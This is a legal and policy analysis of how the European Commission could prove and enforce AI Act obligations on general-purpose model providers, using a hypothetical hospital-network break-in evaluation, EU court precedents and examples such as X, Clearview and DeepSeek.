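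Negligence is easier to prove than intent. In 2006, during a competition inspection, Commission officials sealed an office at the energy company E.ON Energie and later found the seal broken. The Commission fined the company €38 million. According to Agence Europe's *E.ON fine for breaking seal upheld* (2010), the EU's General Court accepted that E.ON had at least been negligent, because it should have taken all necessary measures to prevent tampering. Similarly, the Commission could show that a test was well known, that competitors ran it, and that an AI developer did not, without needing an email in which a manager decides to skip it.

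The Commission has to prove an infringement before fining a provider, even one that has not signed the Code of Practice. Proving an infringement will become harder once a European harmonised standard exists, because Article 55 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) presumes that a provider following such a standard complies with the duties the standard covers.

A misleading answer may be the simplest infringement to prove. If a company told the AI Office that its model had never broken into a network, but the company's records showed that it had done so twelve times, the Commission could fine the company without deciding what the state of the art required.

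### What it must prove to demand mitigation

Article 93 lets the Commission demand mitigation if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Act does not define this phrase, but a concern is less than a finding that harm will occur. The article does not mention fault, so the Commission could demand mitigation from a careful company whose model turned out to be dangerous.

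The concern still needs evidence. EU judges dealt with a comparable question in 2002, when the drug company Pfizer challenged a ban on one of its antibiotics in animal feed. They upheld the ban even though nobody had proved that the antibiotic made human infections harder to treat. But they held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

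For the hospital test, the "at Union level" requirement may be the hardest to meet. With a 30% success rate, an attacker needs an average of about 3.3 attempts for each break-in, or about 4.6 hours at 5,000 seconds per attempt. This would be much more alarming if the replica resembled hospitals across the EU than if it resembled only one badly run hospital. The evaluators should therefore test several networks modelled on hospitals in different member states.

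A mitigation request can be quicker than a fine. According to *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act, model providers have the same procedural rights as companies whose products face ordinary market surveillance. *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) sets out those rights, requiring authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to give the company at least ten working days to comment before they adopt it.

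If the company ignores the request, the Commission can fine it without proving that the company's original evaluation was inadequate. But the company would presumably challenge the test that led to the request, so a court would still have to review that test.

Many cases may never reach a judge. Christoph compares the binding commitments available under Article 93 to those in competition law, where a company offers remedies and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. If a company settles this way, no judge examines the test, but the company has little reason to settle if it thinks the test is weak.

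### From opening to decision

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can request information and evaluate a model before opening proceedings. Opening proceedings means it is considering a fine. If it still sees a case after investigating, it sends the company its preliminary findings.

The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The regulation limits the reply to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in total. Annexes that only provide evidence do not count towards this limit, as long as they are proportionate.

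The evidence will often be much longer than the reply. If each of the hundred hospital attempts takes 500 steps, and each step produces 1,000 characters of logs, the logs contain 50 million characters, or more than 10,000 pages in the same format. The company has to search the logs for mistakes and may want to run the test itself, which takes almost six days. It can ask for an extension, and the Commission should usually grant one in a technical case, since a few weeks' delay does much less harm than an annulled decision.

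The company can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. The company can also hire a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, named in advance, who can normally read the documents on the file without redactions. They may not tell the company what they have read. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

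These rules will create a second market for evaluators. A company's outside experts need to understand frontier-model testing, so they will probably come from the same small pool as the Commission's. A local evaluator could be paid well to look for mistakes in another local evaluator's work, but the Commission would have to consider that contract if it wanted to appoint the evaluator within the following year.

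The company has no access to internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel. But the Commission may disclose any information it needs to prove an infringement. To rely on a test result it received through the panel, it would have to disclose that result.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings. It can reopen them if it based the closure on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

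The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period. For a failure that ended on 31 August 2026, the period would run until the end of August 2031. A request for information on 15 November 2026 would extend it to November 2031. Later steps could extend it again, but only until August 2036, plus any time the case spends in court.

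### Burden of proof and judicial review

The AI Act does not expressly put the burden of proof on the Commission when it fines a GPAI provider. However, EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to companies facing competition fines, giving them the benefit of any reasonable doubt, and would almost certainly do the same for GPAI providers.

Once the Commission has a convincing body of evidence, the company has to produce evidence of its own. E.ON argued that the seal had been past its shelf life, and complained that the General Court had reversed the burden of proof. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2012) rejected the complaint on appeal because the Commission had already established the breach. Likewise, a provider that suggested the testers might have given the model a password would have to support this with evidence from the records.

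The one exception, according to the judgment as quoted by Courthouse News, was that E.ON did not bear the burden of proof where the Commission's own conduct had made it impossible for the company to prove its point. This exception could matter a great deal in an Article 92 evaluation, because the Commission may order the provider to switch off the logs that record the tests, leaving the provider with no record of its own. If the evaluators' records were incomplete, the provider could argue that the Commission had destroyed its means of defence.

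EU judges review the Commission's evidence but do not run tests themselves. In a 2005 merger case involving the packaging company Tetra Laval, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether that evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the Commission's conclusions, even where the Commission has some discretion.

A dispute over titanium dioxide shows how companies can challenge a regulator's scientific finding in court. In 2019 the Commission classified certain powders of this white pigment as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It relied on an opinion from a committee at the European Chemicals Agency. Manufacturers and other companies challenged the classification, and the General Court annulled it in 2022.

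The Commission and France appealed. The law firm Altius, in *Titanium dioxide* (2025), describes the issue as how far courts should defer to a regulator's interpretation of the science. The Court of Justice found that the General Court had gone too far by choosing the value for the particles' density itself, because that choice required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). But it upheld the annulment because the agency's committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors when it assessed a key study.

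The Commission lost because its experts had left something out. Similarly, in a case about an AI model, a judge should not decide whether 500 steps are enough for the model to break into a hospital's computer systems, but could annul a decision if the Commission's experts had ignored that half of the attempts crashed. So the Commission cannot simply adopt an expert's report, and someone at the AI Office has to understand it well enough to notice what is missing.

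A provider can also challenge the experts' knowledge. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared invalid a Commission decision on the import of an electron microscope, partly because nothing showed that the experts consulted had the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geography. The same argument could apply to a team of excellent security testers who had never worked with an AI agent.

The Intel case shows how a weak test can undermine a strong case. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion over rebates that it considered an abuse of Intel's dominant position. The Commission had calculated whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates, although it maintained that it did not need this calculation. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017 because the General Court had not examined all of Intel's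 objections to the calculation. The General Court then found errors in the calculation and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024, ending the dispute 15 years after the original decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court*).

Judges will probably examine a fine more strictly than a mitigation request. A fine requires proof that the company broke a rule, and Article 101 lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the amount. For a mitigation request, judges would have to decide whether the evaluation could reasonably raise a serious concern. The same hospital test could therefore justify a mitigation request without supporting a fine.

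### What evaluators need to record

Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation lists what an evaluator must record. The requirements in the table are based on the objections a provider could raise.

| Record | What to keep from the hospital test | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version name, time and connection for every attempt, and answers to control questions; for published weights, a digital fingerprint of the files | The testers used a different model |
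| Prompts and tools | Every instruction, the software that let the model act, and a copy of the network | The testers gave the model the answer |
| Settings | Randomness, step limits, amount of reasoning, and which safeguards were on | Customers cannot use the model this way |
| Sampling | The number of attempts planned, all attempts made, and reasons for leaving any out | The testers kept only the successes |
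| Scoring | The definition of a break-in, written beforehand, and who or what applied it | The model only got part of the way |
| Raw outputs | Complete, unedited logs of what the model wrote and did | The report misrepresents the logs |
| Error rates | How often the scoring is wrong, and the margin of error | The result is due to chance or faulty scoring |
| Repeat | A second team's methods and results | The result depends on one team's set-up |

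A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluators could send the Commission fingerprints of their instructions, network and scoring rules before the test. If the provider later claimed that the evaluators had changed the rules to get a worse result, the Commission could show that the files had not changed.

Scoring errors can matter more than they seem to. Suppose a program checks the logs and wrongly counts 5% of failed attempts as break-ins, but misses no real ones. If it reports 30 break-ins in 100 attempts, the number of real ones, *t*, follows from:

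*t* + 0.05 × (100 − *t*) = 30, so *t* ≈ 26

This hardly changes the conclusion. But if the program reports only five break-ins, the same calculation gives *t* = 0, so all five could be mistakes. People should therefore check every reported success when successes are rare, along with a sample of the failures.

Chance adds further uncertainty. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% range for the model's true success rate on that network is roughly 22% to 40%. If a second team got 24 successes in as many attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. If it got five, the two teams almost certainly did something differently, and the Commission should find out what differed before it sends any preliminary findings.

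The second team should build at least part of the test itself from the written instructions. If it only reran the first team's software, it would repeat any mistake in that software, such as a password left in a file. A Dutch team could check a French team's result this way, which would give the EU two groups able to defend it. The access decision needs to allow enough time and capacity for both teams.

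The records also have to last. A company may retire a hosted model within a year, while the fine and the appeals could take more than ten years. By then nobody may be able to run the test again, leaving the logs as the only evidence of what happened. Appointed experts must delete data they no longer need, so the Commission should take custody of a complete copy before they do.

### Showing the provider the tests

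The Commission has to let the company examine the method behind a result. It learned this when it blocked UPS from buying its rival TNT Express in 2013. The decision depended on an econometric model of how the merger would affect prices, and the version the Commission finally used differed considerably from the one it had shown UPS.

The courts annulled the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that the Commission’s decision prohibiting the acquisition* (2019), UPS only had to show that it had lost a chance, even a slight one, to defend itself better, not that the Commission would otherwise have decided differently. The need to decide quickly did not excuse the Commission.

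An AI evaluation can easily produce new evidence after the Commission has sent the company its preliminary findings. For example, the experts might improve their scoring program and then count 34 break-ins instead of 30. To use the new figure, the Commission would have to let the company see the new program and comment on it. It is safer to finish the evaluation, including the repeat, before sending the preliminary findings.

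Disclosing a private test to the company can ruin it, since the company could tune its next model to the test. The access rules partly solve this problem by allowing the company's outside experts to inspect the full test on the Commission's premises, while the company receives a redacted version. The company may object that its engineers, who know the model best, can't see the evidence. Its outside experts have one week after getting access to request a version that the company can read, but the Commission grants this only if it is indispensable for the defence.

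In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold a document from the outside experts if disclosure would do too much harm to the party that supplied it. A contractor might ask for this to protect a test it uses for other clients. After the UPS judgment, the Commission would take a serious risk by withholding a test on which its case depended.

A better approach is to build tests that the Commission can disclose and then replace. Evaluators could write a program that generates simulated hospital networks with different layouts, staff and weaknesses, then use several of these networks in a case and disclose them in full. They would also have to explain how they chose the networks, so that the company could check that they had not picked the easiest to attack. The AI Office could keep its most valuable private tests for deciding which models to investigate, and use the replaceable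 ones to prove its cases.

### One model, three evidence files

Suppose an American company releases a frontier model in Europe in September 2026, and the Commission suspects that the model could help criminals attack hospitals across the EU. The table shows three files of evidence the Commission might have.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public tests | A local evaluator with an ordinary account recorded 30 break-ins in 100 attempts |
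| Public tests and company documents | The same result, plus records showing that the company made only ten attempts before release, all unsuccessful, and a message in which an engineer warns that the model's tools kept crashing |
| Article 92 evaluation | Appointed experts recorded 31 break-ins in 100 attempts with safeguards on and 68 with them off; a second team got 28 and 71; three other hospital networks gave similar results |

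With only the public tests, the Commission can show that the model's safeguards did not prevent these attacks. This result is a good reason to request information and perhaps to order access. It does not support a fine, because the Commission knows nothing about how the company evaluated the model. The Commission also cannot use the result to support a mitigation request without an Article 92 evaluation.

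The company's best reply is that it also monitors accounts and would have stopped a real criminal. But that reply is much weaker if the local evaluator attacked the replica for six days and no one suspended its account.

The company's documents make a fine possible. All ten of the company's attempts failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, using the same 95% bound as for outside tests. If the company's own safety policy required stronger safeguards above a 10% success rate, ten attempts could not have shown that the model was below that limit, even if the tools had worked. If the true rate was 30%, ten sound attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03), which suggests that the company's set-up was poor. The Commission could send the company preliminary findings that it had negligently carried out an inadequate evaluation.

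The company would probably answer that the Commission is judging it with hindsight. It might say that the local evaluator used tools nobody had in September, and that its own engineers fixed the crashes before the final ten attempts. To refute this, the Commission would need the logs of those attempts and evidence of what other companies were doing at the time. The hindsight argument would not help the company much against the calculation about the 10% limit, which anyone could have done in September.

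These documents still do not satisfy the condition for a mitigation request, but the Article 92 evaluation probably does. Two teams found similar results on several networks, and the safeguards prevented only about half of the break-ins the model could achieve without them. The experts' 31 successes with safeguards on are close to the local evaluator's 30, so there is no sign that the company gave the experts a weaker model.

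The company's best reply is that no security staff defended the replicas, so the results may exaggerate the danger to real hospitals. The experts could prepare for this by having defenders protect one of the networks. The company might add that criminals could use a competitor's model instead. This is a weaker argument, since each provider has to mitigate the risks of its own model.

The evaluation alone would not justify a fine for inadequate testing, because the company might have tested the model as well as anyone could in September and still missed the danger. The Commission needs both the evaluation and the company's documents, whether it wants to require mitigation or impose a fine. The local evaluator's inexpensive test is still useful in either case because it shows the AI Office exactly what to ask for.

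### Results from uninvited evaluators and foreign institutes

EU courts have not yet ruled on AI test results as evidence. In competition cases, they generally let the Commission use any evidence it obtained lawfully, and they judge that evidence mainly by its reliability. In 2016 the General Court allowed the Commission to use secret recordings of phone calls in a case about a cartel of shrimp traders, even though the trader who made the recordings might have acted unlawfully. The Commission had found them during a lawful inspection and had other evidence as well.

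A test that breached a provider's terms of service would therefore probably be admissible, although the provider could sue the evaluator. Admissibility alone would not give the result much weight. An uninvited evaluator that kept the records in the table would give the AI Office evidence that the provider's experts could examine, rather than just the lead that screenshots of successful attacks would provide.

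Outsiders have no right to take part in the proceedings, except that a downstream provider whose complaint led to them has a right to comment before the Commission closes them. Uuk asked for a formal way for researchers, civil society organisations and affected companies to submit evidence, as third parties can in competition cases, but the final regulation does not include one. They can still send in their results, but the Commission decides what to do with them.

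Anyone who volunteers a document agrees that the Commission may show it to the provider's side under the rules on access to the file. This could deter a small evaluator that wants to keep its methods secret. It may be a bigger obstacle for a foreign government institute, because the institute may have promised the provider confidentiality or used classified information in its tests.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute or the American CAISI would carry more technical weight than those of most uninvited evaluators. But the Commission cannot compel either institute to hand over its logs or explain its methods. A Chinese company could also point to CAISI's political role and argue that the American government has an interest in making Chinese models look dangerous. When a model's weights are public, the Commission can largely avoid this argument by having a local evaluator repeat the test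 and relying on the new result.

A foreign institute's test of a closed model is harder to repeat, particularly if the institute had a version with fewer safeguards. To repeat the test, the Commission would need an access decision. In the meantime, it could use Article 91 to request the provider's copy of the institute's report, if the report is necessary for assessing compliance.

Providers can use foreign results as well. If a British or American institute had found no successful attacks in ten attempts, the provider would cite this in its reply. The Commission would then have to explain why its own experts found 31 successful attacks in 100 attempts, for example by showing that the experts gave the model better tools. If the Commission ignored the foreign result, the provider could argue, as the titanium dioxide companies did, that the experts had left out a relevant factor.

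## Enforcing a decision against a company outside the EU

Once the Commission has evidence that would stand up in court, it still has to make a company outside the EU change its model or pay a fine. By early December 2026, it had not announced a fine or a mitigation request under the GPAI rules, so the best guide to what might happen is how foreign companies have reacted to other European technology laws.

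### Requests, commitments and fines

Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its general duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the hospital case, mitigation might mean better filters against network attacks, and a restriction could mean supplying the model only to verified security firms. The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. By analogy, withdrawing a model would mean that the company stops supplying it to new customers, and recalling it would mean that the company also switches it off for existing ones.

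The Commission cannot switch off a hosted model itself. If a company ignores a request, the main sanction is a fine.

A company can avoid a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case but may not be able to fine the company for the breach. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", and the company could argue that the Commission never requested what the company had offered. Competition law, by contrast, lets the Commission fine companies for breaking binding commitments. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a commitment to offer Windows users a choice of browser.

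The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion:

3% × €30 billion = €900 million

For a company with a turnover of €200 million:

3% × €200 million = €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million

The smaller company could therefore lose 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

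In competition cases, the preceding year is the one before the decision. If the same applies here, a long investigation could raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. If its turnover rose from €10 billion to €30 billion during the investigation, the maximum would triple.

A company that refuses access to its model faces the same maximum fine. Article 101 does not contain the lower maximum that Christoph gives for this infringement, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. In setting the amount, the European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

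The fine does not grow while a company holds out. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge up to 5% of daily worldwide turnover until a company complies, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). For the larger company, that would be:

5% × (€30 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €4.1 million a day

After about 219 days, the company would owe more than the AI Act's maximum of €900 million.

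### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. These measures can keep a model off the market.

Uuk supports this power because a failure in one model can spread quickly to the products built on it. CCIA Europe urges caution because an order against one model could disrupt many of those products.

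The AI Act itself does not mention interim measures against GPAI models. The European Commission bases the implementing regulation on two articles of the Act. Article 92(6) allows detailed rules for evaluations, and Article 101(6) allows detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. Keeping a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a fine, and EU courts let the Commission use an implementing regulation to work out the details of a law but not to add to it. EU lawmakers provided for interim measures in the Digital Services Act, so a company could argue that lawmakers left such measures out of the AI Act on purpose.

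The Commission's best answer comes from a 1980 case in which Camera Care, a British retailer, wanted interim measures in a dispute with the camera maker Hasselblad. The competition rules of the time did not mention such measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission's power to end infringements implied a power to take urgent temporary measures. The Commission could similarly argue that its power to request a model's withdrawal implies a power to order a temporary withdrawal. Recital 164, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, supports this a little. It says the Act can be enforced "inter alia" (among other things) through such requests, which suggests that there are other ways to enforce it.

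CCIA Europe also objects that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. This objection is easier to answer because Article 94 of the Act already gives them the procedural rights in EU market surveillance law. In an emergency, an authority may act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and then review the measure.

The Commission can use its Article 5(3) power to issue interim orders only before it opens proceedings, a limit that Uuk called arbitrary. If it opened proceedings against OpenAI this winter and testers then found an urgent danger, it could not use this power in that case. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine.

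The legal basis for using Article 5(3) is therefore doubtful, and if the Commission relied on it in its first case, it might spend years defending its power to act instead of its evidence. The Commission would do better to request a restriction or withdrawal under Article 93. It can postpone the hearing in an emergency, and it can fine a company that ignores the request.

### Collecting a fine

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission fine is enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic, and the Commission can then use ordinary national procedures to seize the company's property. A company that appeals normally has to pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. How much the Commission can collect by force depends on what property the company has in the EU.

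| What the company has in the EU | What the Commission can seize | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries | Bank accounts, property, and the parent's shares in its subsidiaries | The subsidiary may not be the provider |
| Customers but no subsidiary | Money that customers owe the company | The company can stop selling |
| Only an authorised representative | Probably nothing | The representative does not owe the fine |
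| Nothing | Nothing, unless the company later acquires assets in the EU | Foreign courts rarely collect another government's fines |

If a company has subsidiaries, the Commission has to address its decision to the right company in the group. An American developer's Dublin subsidiary may only sell subscriptions, while the parent is the provider. In competition law, the Commission can hold companies in the same group jointly liable, but no court has decided whether it can do so under the AI Act.

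The dispute over Elon Musk's social media platform X may provide some guidance. The Commission directed its Digital Services Act fine at Musk and xAI Holdings as well as X, and all three appealed, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*.

Suppose the company with a turnover of €200 million has no subsidiary in the EU, but European firms pay it €500,000 a month to use its model. A national court could order those firms to pay the Commission instead. Collecting the maximum fine of €15 million would take 30 months, and the company could end the payments at any time by cutting off those customers.

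An authorised representative does little to help the Commission collect a fine. The Digital Services Act allows authorities to hold a foreign company's legal representative liable for the company's breaches, but the AI Act has no such rule for representatives of GPAI providers. The representative can pass the decision on to the company, but the Commission cannot make the representative pay the fine.

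If the company has no assets in the EU, the Commission can wait to collect a fine. It has five years after the decision becomes final, and each attempt to collect restarts that period. Unlike the period for imposing a fine, this one has no overall maximum, so the fine could still be enforceable if the company opened a European office ten years later.

The Commission may also be able to use the AI Office's market surveillance powers to block a company's own chatbot. These powers include requiring internet companies to restrict access to a website if a system poses a serious risk and nothing else works. Blocking the chatbot would not stop other companies from using the model through an API.

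### Weights that people have already downloaded

If the Commission asks a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, the provider can delete the files from its own website and from platforms such as Hugging Face, but it cannot retrieve copies that other people have made. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models, which is true of those copies but not of the official downloads.

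Article 93 allows the Commission to make requests only to providers, so it can't use that article against a European cloud company that hosts a copy of the model. National authorities can act against dangerous AI systems built on the model. The Commission can also ask platforms to remove the model's files voluntarily, but anyone with a copy can upload them again elsewhere.

If a model can break into hospitals' computer systems, the most useful response would probably be defensive. A local evaluator could run the weights on its own computers to find out which weaknesses the model exploits, so that hospitals could fix them. The evaluator could also publish a version with stronger safeguards for legitimate users, although criminals would still have the original.

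### DeepSeek, Clearview and X

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. The authority issued an order against the chatbot two days later, after DeepSeek denied being subject to European law. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal, leaving them to decide whether to remove it in Germany.

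In January 2026 Italy's competition authority announced that it had closed a separate case against DeepSeek after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly about false answers. A company may therefore settle with European regulators even after denying that they have authority over it.

The Italian data protection authority could act within two days partly because data protection law requires companies to demonstrate that they comply. Under the AI Act, the Commission would still have to prove the infringement if a company refused to answer.

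Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition search engine for police from billions of photos it copied from the internet. European data protection authorities have fined it repeatedly.

| Country | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for failing to comply with the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
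| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines against Clearview total €95.7 million. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision by saying that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

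The authorities needed little help from Clearview to prove their case, because people had asked the company for their data and received search results containing their own photos. An outside test of a public AI model can provide similarly direct evidence, but it can't show how well the company tested the model before release.

Clearview also had little to lose in Europe. The leading American AI companies have European customers and offices, so the Commission should find it easier to collect fines from them. Clearview's position is closer to that of a Chinese developer that gives away its weights and earns nothing in the EU.

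X had much more to lose. On 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings, the Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertisement archive was not transparent enough, and that it had failed to give researchers access to public data.

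X appealed on 16 February 2026, alleging "prosecutorial bias" and an incomplete investigation, according to Gript. But it also relabelled "verified" users as "premium" and proposed better access for researchers. AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted this plan on 15 July and gave X six months to carry it out, subject to an independent audit. The Commission could ask for a similar audit of an AI company's commitments, and a local evaluator might be able to conduct it.

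Most of X's breaches were visible from outside the company. Anyone could buy a checkmark, and researchers knew when X had refused them data. In a GPAI case, a missing summary of training content would be about as easy to prove, but an inadequate safety evaluation would be much harder. The Commission also had stronger powers against X, including inspections and daily penalties, than it has against GPAI providers, so a GPAI provider might take longer to comply.

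### American objections

The US government has applied to support X and Musk before the EU's General Court (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The court has to decide whether to let it intervene (Crofts, *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*, August 2026).

Brett Shumate of the Justice Department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That description would fit an AI company that sells access to its model from California and has no office in Europe better than it fits X, which has a subsidiary in Dublin. EU courts will probably reject the argument even for such an AI company, because in the Intel case they accepted that the Commission can act against conduct abroad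 that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

The Commission has stood by its fine against X, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the case "very solid", according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) shows that France publicly supported the fine within days of the decision.

The US can also put pressure on European companies. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what it called discrimination against American ones. It named Mistral and Capgemini among the possible targets. Capgemini now leads the AI Office's consortium on cyber offence, so American pressure on its other business could affect a local evaluator working for the Commission.

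According to Brussels Signal, Republicans in the US House of Representatives describe the Digital Services Act as a threat to American free speech. They would find it easier to allege censorship if European regulators found that a model manipulates its users' political views than if the regulators demanded that a model stop hacking into hospital computer systems.

Other governments share the EU's concern about frontier models. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing before release, with qualified outside experts assessing the risks. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. The US and China, where most leading developers are based, did not sign, nor did France or the UK.

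### Leaving the European market

A company can respond to European rules by delaying its models or withholding them from the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because of unpredictable regulation. Apple postponed its AI features in the EU the same year but released them in spring 2025. European officials have also experienced depending on a foreign company's decision during ENISA's long wait for Mythos.

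Members of the European Parliament disagree about how much influence the EU has. Sceptics point out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Az EU csak álmodik az MI-fékezésről von der Leyen ígérete ellenére* (2026).

The EU's influence over a company depends largely on how much the company earns there. Suppose that the company with a turnover of €30 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or €6 billion a year:

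€900 million ÷ €6 billion × 365 ≈ 55 days

Even the maximum fine would cost it less than two months of European sales, so leaving the EU to avoid paying would make little sense. But if the company with a turnover of €200 million made only 1% of its sales in the EU, or €2 million a year, the maximum fine of €15 million would equal seven and a half years of European sales, and the company would probably leave and refuse to pay.

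The larger company might still withhold a model if the EU demanded expensive changes to it. The Commission would then lose its right to have future versions evaluated, while criminals elsewhere could still use the model to attack European hospitals. The Commission should therefore ask for mitigation first if that would deal with the danger, and order withdrawal only if the provider can't or won't make the model safe.

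European firms that build on the model would also have reason to oppose its withdrawal. The Irish recruitment firm, for example, would have to move its tool to another model and retest it at its own expense. A large provider could expect many such customers to urge the Commission to settle.
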